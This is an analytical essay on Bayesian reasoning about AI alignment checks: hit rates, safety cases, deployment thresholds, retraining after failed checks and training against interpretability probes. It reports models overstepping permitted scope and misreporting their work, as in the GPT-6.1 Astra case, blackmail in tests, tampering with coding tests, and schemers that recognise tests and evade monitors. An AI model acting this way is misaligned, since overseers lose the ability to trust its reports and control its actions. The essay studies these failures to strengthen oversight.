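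To interpret an odd finding, researchers have to estimate how often an aligned model would show it. If the concealment feature were active in 60% of misaligned models and 30% of aligned ones, finding it would halve the odds that the model is aligned, lowering confidence from 90% to about 82%. If it were active in 33% and 30%, confidence would hardly change. Researchers can't infer these rates from the feature's label, but they could get a rough estimate by looking for the same feature in comparable models with and without a planted defect.

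A suspicious finding is also weaker evidence if the inspector searched many places. If an inspector examines 100 unrelated features, and each has a 1% chance of looking suspicious in an aligned model, then 63% of aligned models will have at least one suspicious feature. The relevant likelihood ratio is the one for finding at least one suspicious feature among the 100, which is far closer to 1 than the ratio for a single feature chosen beforehand. This is another reason to write down the expected findings before looking, ideally with rough likelihood ratios.

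### Uncertainty about the hit rate

The calculations so far assume a known hit rate. Suppose instead that the developer knows only that the check caught all ten misaligned models in a test. Using the observed 100% as the hit rate in the formula would mean dividing by zero, and a single pass would make the developer certain that the model is aligned, which is absurd.

The denominator of the ratio should be the chance that a misaligned model passes, averaged over all the hit rates the check might have. If every hit rate seemed equally plausible before the test, ten successes out of ten leave an average miss rate of one in twelve. A pass then gives about a 99.0% probability that the model is aligned. With a hit rate of 69%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for ten out of ten, that probability is 96.5%.

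Those calculations assume that the ten test models resemble the model under examination. The larger doubt is usually that they do not. Let $u$ be the probability that, if this model is misaligned, the check is *blind* to it, meaning that the model is as likely to pass as an aligned one. Even if the check never misses in any other case, a misaligned model still passes with probability at least $u(1-f)$, so

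$$\frac{1-f}{P(\text{pass}\mid M)} \le \frac{1-f}{u(1-f)} = \frac{1}{u}$$

If there is a 10% chance that the check is blind to the model's misalignment, a pass can multiply the odds that the model is aligned by at most 10. If those odds start at 9 to 1, a pass can't raise confidence above about 98.9%, however well the check did on test models. Running the same check again doesn't raise the limit, because a check that is blind to the model will still be blind to it. To get from 90% to 99.9%, a pass would have to multiply the odds by 111, so the developer would have to be more than 99% sure that the check isn't blind. Results on planted defects can't currently justify that much confidence that a check would detect scheming.

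*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a related limit for audits that count failures. In its model, true alignment is $C/(C+U)$, where $U$ is the number of hidden failures and $C$ is the number of cases already accounted for. An audit detects each hidden failure with probability $p$ and finds $X$ of them, so its raw result is $C/(C+X)$. If $p$ is known, replacing $X$ with $X/p$ corrects for the missed failures. If $p$ is unknown, the raw result gives only an upper bound on true alignment.

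Suppose $C = 90$ and an audit finds 5 failures. The raw figure is about 95%. If the audit detects half of all failures, the corrected figure is 90%, and if it detects a tenth, the corrected figure is 64%. The audit finds 5 failures in both cases, so its findings can't show which corrected figure is right.

The bound does not apply to every audit. An audit that estimates a success rate from a sample can make a model look worse than it is, for example by sampling the hardest cases. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also warns that if detection gets worse with scale, which is plausible for behaviour selected to evade audits, the audited figure can stay roughly constant while true alignment falls towards zero. This is another reason to measure the hit rate again for each new model.

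Some researchers who have tried to build such arguments for real models have published them without numbers. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) outlines several arguments a developer could make against the risk of scheming, but says there is no scientific consensus on what evidence would validate the assumptions behind them. One contributor worked on quantitative versions, but the final paper left them out.

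Barrett and colleagues assessed whether each piece of DeepMind's evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio measures. They graded the evidence in words instead of giving point estimates, because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. They judged Gemini's results to be moderate support for the claim that it lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

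The two reviewers who did this weighing found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the resulting grades were not directly useful. The arithmetic seems to have the same benefit and limitation. Nobody should quote 97.7% as the probability that a particular frontier model is aligned, but a developer can vary the inputs to see which changes the answer most. In the worked example, the share of misaligned models that are scheming has the largest effect, followed by how often the check catches them.

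## Deciding what to do with the result

In 2022 Neel Nanda published a list of ways that interpretability could make AI safer, and Rohin Shah objected to one of them, auditing a trained model. He argued that if the audit finds that the model is fine, it would have been fine without the audit. If the audit finds that the model would kill people, the developer won't deploy it, but someone else will deploy a similar one. Shah expected this to be another company that means no harm but tries the same approach, and either lacks the tools to inspect its model or isn't careful enough to use them.

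Shah saw one way an audit could help, which was by convincing people that models like the one audited are dangerous, and so gaining time. This would matter only if people were uncertain about the danger beforehand, the evidence convinced most of them, and the extra time made the difference. He doubted that the world could coordinate on holding back, especially as AI became cheaper to build. He was more hopeful about using interpretability during training to keep a model from becoming deceptive, though he thought developers could do both.

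One participant replied that every major company might eventually have good inspection tools. A company with a long lead would then have time to retrain after a failed audit. If one training method kept producing unsafe models, the company could also warn other developers, who might take the warning seriously.

Another participant thought retraining would help only a developer who understood what had gone wrong, because a second model trained the same way would probably have the same fault. On this view, auditing is mainly quality control for a developer who already has good reason to trust the method. Others expected that somebody would ignore the warnings and deploy a model that was mostly useful but not fully aligned.

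In March 2023 Shah added that his comment had understated the value of auditing. If people know that a company audits its models deeply, they worry less that it will deploy something risky, and have less reason to race to beat it. He had no strong opinion on how this would turn out but thought it was important.

### What happens to the models that fail

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the check with a 60% hit rate stops 60 of the 100 misaligned models and 45 of the 900 aligned ones. Without the check, 100 misaligned models would go into use. With it, the number depends on what happens to the 60. Let $s$ be the share of the 60 cases that end with no misaligned model in use, either because the developer repairs the model or because nobody deploys a similar one. Then

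$$\text{misaligned models in use} = 100 - 60s$$

If $s=1$, only 40 misaligned models go into use. If developers repair half of the other 60 and rivals deploy equivalents of the rest, the number rises to 70. If $s=0$, as Shah feared, the number is still 100, and the check's only effect is to delay 45 aligned models.

The last case requires each substitute to have the same fault as the model it replaces. If rivals instead replaced all 105 stopped models with models whose faults were unrelated, and 10% of these were misaligned, about 51 misaligned models would go into use in total, far fewer than 100. Since 57% of the stopped models were misaligned, replacing them makes things worse only if more than 57% of the substitutes are misaligned.

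AI companies train their models in similar ways, so the models' faults are probably related. A commenter on *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about the Alignment Research Center's plans, had the impression that recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at similar rates in all companies' models, despite large differences in the companies' approaches to alignment. If so, a developer that finds a fault may do more good by warning the others than by quietly holding back its own model.

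Shah's point about models that pass is true, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which models are fine. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is aligned, $B$ the benefit of deploying an aligned model, and $L$ the harm from deploying a misaligned one. Leaving rivals aside, deployment is worthwhile if

$$pB > (1-p)L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{B}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds of alignment in this example are 9 to 1 before the check, about 21 to 1 after a pass and 0.75 to 1 after a failure. If the harm is 5 times the benefit, the developer would deploy the model without a check, so only a failure changes the decision. If it is 15 times the benefit, the developer would not deploy an unchecked model, and a pass makes deployment reasonable. If it is 1,000 times the benefit, neither result would justify deployment. The developer would need much stronger evidence, or safeguards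 that reduce the harm.

### Evidence of danger without a remedy

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a harsher objection in a 2021 debate with Shah. Shah had suggested that AI assistants could label the parts of a network in terms people understand, rewrite it as readable code, and search for inputs that make it behave badly. Yudkowsky answered that better transparency would give developers "stronger evidence that our systems are planning to kill us", but no way to make the systems stop.

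Shah replied that developers could change the system by training the model on the bad inputs the assistants found. He expected Yudkowsky to call this playing tricks with loss functions, the formulas that training is meant to minimise. Yudkowsky said he had always expected people to try such tricks but did not expect them to be enough.

Yudkowsky then imagined researchers at DeepMind noticing that their AI had begun to manipulate people. They recognise the warning sign, but the easy fixes only hide it without removing its cause. Meanwhile, AI becomes easier for everyone else to build, so the researchers can only wait for another group to cause a disaster. Shah agreed that people would be in trouble if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky believed and nobody had already arranged to avoid a race. They disagreed mainly about how likely developers are to find a remedy.

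Developers have fixed or reduced some recent faults. Anthropic, for example, greatly reduced Claude's blackmailing in tests by changing its training data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access, built new evaluations from the failures and improved the model's alignment. It then restored limited access, with more monitoring and more control for users.

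These cases show that finding a fault can lead to a useful response. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because both models misbehaved openly enough for people to study what they did. In OpenAI's case, some of the benefit may have come from the extra monitoring and control.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano takes a position between Shah's and Yudkowsky's. He thinks that detecting misalignment could motivate better alignment work and support regulation, but that "we may not have great responses available". Developers can use the failures they observe to improve training and monitoring, but more effort on these methods might eventually stop helping. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

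Christiano also expects a delay to last months or years, not decades. He thinks even dramatic evidence of severe risk would probably not delay uncontrollable AI by four years, and that people would spend much of the extra time dealing with immediate threats. He therefore wants to develop another approach before the existing ones fail. If he is roughly right, developers can still do something useful with most of the faults they find today, but they should not assume this will remain true.

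### Evidence that convinces other people

Even when a remedy exists, it may be expensive, and the people who must approve it may not believe the check's result. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to persuade them by itself.

Greenblatt imagines a tool that reads a model's internals and answers questions about them honestly. The tool reports that an action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't understand how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. He doubts that this would persuade a company to take strong action, even if theory and experiments supported the tool extremely well. He expects the same if an interpretability method decodes deceptive reasoning, or if a deception probe responds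 more strongly when researchers give the model a fake chance to escape.

Greenblatt thinks evidence will be convincing only if at least part of it is behaviour that many people can recognise as bad. An inspector could use internal evidence to find an input on which the model does something plainly harmful. The inspector must not search too hard, because enough effort might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence can also help explain behaviour that people have already seen. If a model sabotaged safety research, for example, its internals might help show whether it had a dangerous aim. Greenblatt expects internal evidence to work better as support than as the main argument.

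Readings of a model's internals could be persuasive if they also predicted its behavior. Anthropic combined internal and behavioral evidence more simply when it used Claude Mythos 5's internals to judge whether the model's reckless actions were innocent mistakes.

Greenblatt's argument is about what people will believe, which may not match the strength of the evidence. But some of their doubt would be reasonable. In the example with 1,000 models, 43% of those that failed were aligned, so a manager who had seen several false alarms would have good reason to ask for confirmation. Requiring bad behaviour in every case would go too far, because a successful schemer might not behave badly until it was too late. Greenblatt also acknowledges that if a model's harmful actions become too subtle for people to understand even with help, they could leave no evidence that would convince anyone.

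A finding that convinces only some people can still be useful. Employees who are convinced could restrict what the model can do, and researchers could use the finding to study how to prevent misalignment. A company could also commit in advance to acting on a certain result, so that nobody has to persuade everyone again once it comes in. Greenblatt suggests a binding contract, which would work like a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment.

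### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of poor alignment results. It had planned to release the model in October through ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from that report and from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

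*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain told the Journal the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not identify. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often those evaluations miss a misaligned model or flag an aligned one.

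Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", meaning stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it work through obstacles.

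This trade-off suggests that training the model to be persistent may also have taught it to ignore limits. Its inaccurate reports are worrying because supervisors may rely on them. But they do not show that the model has a hidden aim, since a model that had learned only to make its work look complete could give the same reports.

The findings Jain described were all about behaviour, which fits Greenblatt's view of what persuades decision-makers. People can understand that a model acted without permission and then misreported what it did, even if they know nothing about activations. Comparing the model with its previous version also helped, because OpenAI could see that the model had got worse without first defining perfect alignment.

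Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, look for the root cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This plan resembles the loop of diagnosis and retraining in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it shelved the earlier version. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The release suggests that OpenAI was satisfied with its response, but does not show whether that response removed the cause of the problems or only made them less frequent in tests.

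The case partly answers Shah's objection. Because of the tests, OpenAI held back one model with known faults and had time to work on them, although other companies did not stop and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 during those seven weeks. The decision was easier because OpenAI already had an earlier Astra model on the market and did not have to abandon the base model. A company would find it much harder to act on a finding that its whole training method was unsafe.

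### How a check fits into a safety case

A developer can use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, to set out how a check will affect a decision before running the check. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it, so a developer could need one long before release.

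In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the argument covers three kinds of protection. The first is alignment training, which includes repairing training tasks that a model could exploit and watching for signs that it recognises tests. The second is containment, or keeping the model inside a secure environment. The third is monitoring, which should catch known kinds of misaligned behaviour quickly.

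An alignment check mainly supports the claim that training has not produced a dangerous model. The developer would need to report the check's error rates and the kinds of misalignment researchers tested it on. The other two protections matter if the model is misaligned anyway, and the developer has to estimate how well they would work against misaligned models the check misses.

Take the earlier example with 80 cases of ordinary misalignment and 20 schemers among 1,000 models, and suppose that containment and monitoring together fail against 5% of the ordinary cases and 50% of the schemers. Without a check, 14 of the 1,000 models would get past these safeguards, a risk of 1.4%. The check in that example passes 875 models, including 4 with ordinary misalignment and 16 schemers, so the remaining risk is

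$$\frac{4\times0.05 + 16\times0.50}{875} \approx 0.94\%$$

The check lowers the share of misaligned models from 10% to 2.3%, but it lowers the risk that a misaligned model gets past the other safeguards by only about a third. The safeguards fail against 14% of all misaligned models, but this average no longer applies after the check, because most of the misaligned models that pass are schemers, which are more likely to get past the safeguards. A developer who multiplied 14% by 2.3% would calculate a risk of 0.32%, about a third of the true figure.

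OpenAI's proposal includes a way to look for mistakes like this. Someone from another team searches for holes in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and presents the findings in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Under the proposal, senior leaders then review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the training run, which protects against one overconfident leader but is less effective against an assumption that all the reviewers share.

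The safety case also has to remain valid while training continues. OpenAI wants developers to have a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate it. The same should apply if researchers discover that a model had recognised most of the tests it passed as tests. Training should also stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time.

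The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They do not apply to use inside the company or by the public, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. In November, OpenAI described safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. It relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and gives alignment more weight as the model gains wider access. An error in an alignment check could therefore matter more after release, when the model is no longer confined to a secure environment.

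### Thresholds set in advance

A developer could still approve a weak safety case if nobody had decided beforehand what result would be bad enough to stop a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' safety policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if protections are inadequate. Most of OpenAI's formal commitments depend on what a model can do, and they cover much less about what it is disposed to do.

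OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A system that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are closer to misalignment, but they are only research categories and don't carry the same commitments. An alignment check may help show that the safeguards are adequate, but under the framework a failed check does not automatically block release.

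People also make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The new framework kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by August.

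Some developers have made broad commitments about misalignment. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes one policy that requires an "affirmative case" explaining how the company has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The company must make this case, but it also decides what level of risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's September guidelines come closer to a threshold for alignment checks. According to The Indian Express, they call for specific blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a company would not release a model if recognising a test affected its choices in more than 40% of audit transcripts. Mythos 5.2 would have failed, because Anthropic's count was 43%. The company would then have to improve its tests or change the model before release, even if its leaders found the results reassuring. A real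 threshold would need evidence about how much less a company learns from a check when the model recognises it.

A company that sets strict thresholds alone may lose ground to its rivals. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued for shared standards partly because its own pause in training and testing in September had hurt its competitive position.

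Shared standards could bring the benefit Shah described in 2023, since a company would have less reason to race if it trusted its rivals' checks. That trust is hard to justify at present. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

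OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because those come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust OpenAI about much of this.

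## Retraining after a failed check without spoiling the check

A developer who finds a fault in a model will usually change the training and try again. If the next model passes, the developer can't just reuse the original prior and the check's original error rates in Bayes' rule. The earlier failure was evidence against the training method, so the prior for the next model should be lower. The changes to the training may also have made it easier for a misaligned model to pass.

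### Discarding a model or training it to pass

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott compared two ways of using a test for misalignment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 survey of the dispute, recounts his example. A developer has a list of training ideas, and an idea picked at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

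One strategy is to train a model, run the test only when training is over, throw the model away if it fails, and pick another idea. Of every 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. In odds form,

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 1$$

so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Only 18% of models pass, which means the developer should expect to train between five and six of them.

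The other strategy is to penalize the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training could then make a misaligned model pass by changing its weights slightly, without making it aligned. Nearly every model would pass, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1, and the chance that the model is aligned would stay at about 10%. MacDermott thinks this outcome is probable but not certain, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the course of training.

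He compares the strategies to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob advertises the sentence on a poster around the corner, so the first person to reach him may just have looked it up.

MacDermott was answering the claim that a developer who detects misalignment can only pause AI development or train against the detector. Discarding the model and trying something else is another option, but it works only as well as the ideas and the test allow. If 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds after a pass are

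$$\frac{1}{99}\times 2 = \frac{2}{99}$$

which is a probability of about 2%.

### Attempts that share a fault

In MacDermott's example, each attempt has a 10% chance of working, regardless of how earlier attempts turned out. A commenter on his post expected real attempts to be correlated, because there is a decent chance that alignment is easy and many ideas work, and a decent chance that it is hard and almost none do. MacDermott agreed that testing matters only if some ideas work and others don't, but he doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

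Attempts at a single company probably have even more in common than ideas from a varied list. A company that rewinds the finetuning, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-6.1 Astra, keeps the same base model, so any fault from pretraining remains in the next attempt. The same people also design the new training, with much the same beliefs about what works.

Suppose there are even odds that a family of training methods works. If it does, 90% of its models are aligned, and if it doesn't, 1% are. With MacDermott's test, the chance that a model passes is

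$$0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.82$$

if the family works, and

$$0.01\times0.9 + 0.99\times0.1 = 0.108$$

if it doesn't. The first term in each sum is the chance that the model is aligned and passes. For a pass on the first attempt, the probability that the model is aligned is therefore

$$\frac{0.5\times0.81 + 0.5\times0.009}{0.5\times0.82 + 0.5\times0.108} = \frac{0.4095}{0.464} \approx 88\%$$

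Now suppose that three models fail before one passes. A family that works produces three failures in a row with probability 0.18³, or about 0.0058. A family that doesn't work does so with probability 0.892³, or about 0.71. The two possibilities no longer deserve equal weight, so these figures replace the 0.5s:

$$\frac{0.0058\times0.81 + 0.71\times0.009}{0.0058\times0.82 + 0.71\times0.108} \approx \frac{0.0111}{0.0814} \approx 14\%$$

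| First pass comes on | Chance, before that attempt, that the family works | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 50% | 88% |
| Attempt 2 | 17% | 63% |
| Attempt 3 | 4% | 30% |
| Attempt 4 | 0.8% | 14% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. Confidence falls because each failure makes it more likely that the whole family is bad, and most models from a bad family that pass are misaligned ones that the test missed. A developer who reported only the last result would still claim 88% after the fourth attempt.

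### Looking for the cause

Retrying blindly draws another model from the same family, while looking for the cause of the failures is an attempt to find a better family. Suppose the developer discovers after the three failures that some coding tasks rewarded tampering with the tests, and repairs those tasks. If this discovery is convincing enough to restore even odds that the new method works, a model that passes again has an 88% chance of being aligned. If it only justifies a 20% chance that the method works, the figure is about 68%. Both are far above the 14% for a pass after blind retries, so a good diagnosis can matter more than a better test.

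The developer can also test the diagnosis, for instance by training smaller models with and without the suspect tasks and checking whether the fault appears only in those trained with them.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends that developers identify at least the approximate cause before they retrain, so that they treat it instead of "masking the first symptoms". They might search the reinforcement learning logs and the training data, or run evaluations on several training snapshots to see when the fault appeared. They could also run a slower, more detailed version of the check that the model failed. In easy cases, the remedy may be to redesign one reward or remove a batch of badly labelled data.

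Masking is a risk because the quickest fix is often to train on examples that resemble the failed test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained this way, so its good score on the blackmail tests was weak evidence about how it would behave in other situations.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively proposes a less direct way to use a failed check. Another AI describes the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, and developers turn the descriptions into principles to train on. The survey predicts that this would encourage good behaviour more, and hidden misbehaviour less, than penalising whatever the monitor flagged. That seems plausible, because Claude did much better after training on ethical reasons than after training on examples of refusal alone. However, the method still uses information from the monitor.

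Passing a check after retraining is stronger evidence that the fault is gone if the retraining was based on a good diagnosis. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the developer of a misaligned model makes one blind change to its training. The change has a 10% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of removing only the sign that the check detects, and an 80% chance of doing neither. If the model then passes, there is a 50% chance that the fault is gone. Now suppose a change based on a good diagnosis has a 60% chance of removing the fault and the same 10% chance of removing only the sign. After a pass, the chance that the fault is gone is then 86%. Passing a second check as well raises it to about 97%, if that check played no part in finding or fixing the fault, catches 80% of the models that are still faulty, and raises no false alarms.

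### How many rounds are safe

In MacDermott's original example, each attempt has a 9% chance of producing an aligned model that passes and a 9% chance of producing a misaligned one that passes. The first model to pass is therefore equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, however many attempts it takes. But retraining raises the overall chance of releasing a misaligned model, from 9% if the developer gives up after one failure to 50% if they continue until a model passes.

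Each round of retraining and checking removes the misaligned models that the check can detect and leaves the ones it can't. If a training method never produces an aligned model, a model can pass only when the check misses its misalignment. This selection is stronger if the developer adjusts the training after each failure, because they will keep any adjustment that leads to a pass, including one that only hides the fault.

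*Putting up Bumpers* gives a rough idea of how many rounds of retraining are tolerable. It says that with excellent versions of all the checks it lists, a developer could plausibly go through the loop thousands of times without meaningfully weakening them. With only two or three checks and bad luck, even a handful of rounds could lead to failure. The essay gives no calculation for either figure, but says the answer depends on the quality and diversity of the checks and on how likely misalignment seemed at the start.

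The estimate depends heavily on how diverse the checks are. Suppose that every attempt produces a misaligned model, and that each of six checks independently catches 80% of misaligned models. A model passes all six with probability $0.2^6$, or about one in 15,600, so the chance that at least one model passes in a thousand attempts is only 6%. With two such checks, the chance is 18% after just five attempts.

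Now suppose that 1% of misaligned models get past all six checks for the same reason, perhaps because they recognise tests and keep the relevant thoughts where the internal tools can't detect them. A hundred attempts then have about a 64% chance of letting a misaligned model through, and a thousand are almost certain to. The estimate of thousands of rounds therefore holds only if such shared failures are extremely rare, which nobody has shown. The essay says that it will be hard to be highly confident in the figure, and that developers who need many rounds should look for new checks to introduce late in the process.

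Some failures should make developers doubt the checks as well as the model. In one of the essay's examples, a model's internals show it reasoning carefully about how to evade behavioural tests. In another, a model plainly misbehaves in a honeypot while the methods that examine its internals show nothing wrong. Retraining and running the same checks again would be a poor response to either, because developers would have a specific reason to distrust a passing result.

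### Training on internal signals

A developer could also use interpretability during training, for example by rewarding a model when a probe classifies its activations as honest. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that this trains partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability results "The Most Forbidden Technique". He thinks developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on the results of their analysis tools, because they need those tools to detect misbehavior.

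In experiments, models trained against a detector sometimes improved and sometimes learned only to satisfy it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that even training on outputs alone can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable check.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, accepts the objection for language models but thinks a different design might escape it. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he argues that the human brain already does something similar. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs as well as to sights and sounds.

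According to Byrnes, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants but does not directly rewrite the belief that triggered it. In a language model, training adjusts the same weights that produce the activations a probe reads, so it can change the reading without changing the model's aim. Byrnes doesn't claim that separating beliefs from desires would be enough. A deceptive plan that happened to avoid detection could still earn reward and become more common. His defence applies to a type of AI that nobody has built, so it offers little support for training today's models on probe readings.

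In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda defends research on such training for present models. He says he doesn't know whether it would be good to use in frontier models, but considers it a clear mistake not to find out. He argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a stand-in but not internals. Using internals might even make some goals easier to specify, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons and not because someone is watching.

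Bronson Schoen replied that the main question is whether a *held-out* check remains, meaning one whose results are never used as a training signal. A developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. A developer who trains on the activations and stops seeing bad behaviour may have no way left to tell whether the model improved or only became harder to read. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it causes concealment, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

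Nanda answered that "internals" covers many methods, and that training on one doesn't necessarily break the rest. If simple probes stop working, more complex probes or activation oracles might still work. He worries more about probes that developers keep refitting during training, since this could teach a model to avoid representations that any probe can easily read. If the probe is frozen during training, he expects researchers could probably fit a new one afterwards and use it as a check.

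The interpretability company Goodfire has produced some of the most relevant evidence. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, or false factual claims, in Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's long answers. The model then maintained, retracted or corrected each flagged claim. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores went into the reward.

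The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the new model could not raise its score by changing its own activations unless it also changed its text. Computing the rewards with probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web searches.

The whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The model accounted for only 10 percentage points of this. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it was not reducing hallucinations by saying less. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as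 on the frozen copy's, which is some evidence that training on the probes had not spoiled them.

This is a useful but limited counterexample to the claim that training on internals must fail. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers, so the evaluation would tend to share any labeling mistakes, although the team audited the labels by hand. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might eventually make the model evade the probes. A scheming model would also have an aim to protect, unlike a model that hallucinates.

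Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. Developers might therefore use sparse autoencoders in training and reserve activation oracles and AI investigators for testing. Goodfire acknowledges that this is still hypothetical, and that both sets might fail together if they rely on the same assumptions about how models represent things.

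### When a signal belongs in training

A reply to MacDermott on the same forum argued that his conclusion is not a general rule. For any way of training $T$, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(M\mid T)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid A,T)}{P(\text{pass}\mid M,T)}$$

Training on a test can raise the share of models that are aligned while making the test worse at catching misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example, discarding failed models gives even odds that a model that passes is aligned. If training on the test made it useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better to train on it, and would need only one attempt. If the share rose to less than 50%, discarding failed models would be better.

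The reply adds that a signal may be more useful early in training, when a model is too weak to fake it and its values may not yet have settled. It also recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad. This works better than picking ideas at random until one passes.

I think the algebra is right, but it leaves the developer with a practical problem.

Once models are trained on the check, nearly all of them pass it, so we can't tell from the passes whether the share of aligned models rose to 60% or stayed at 10%. To find out, we need a check that wasn't used in training.

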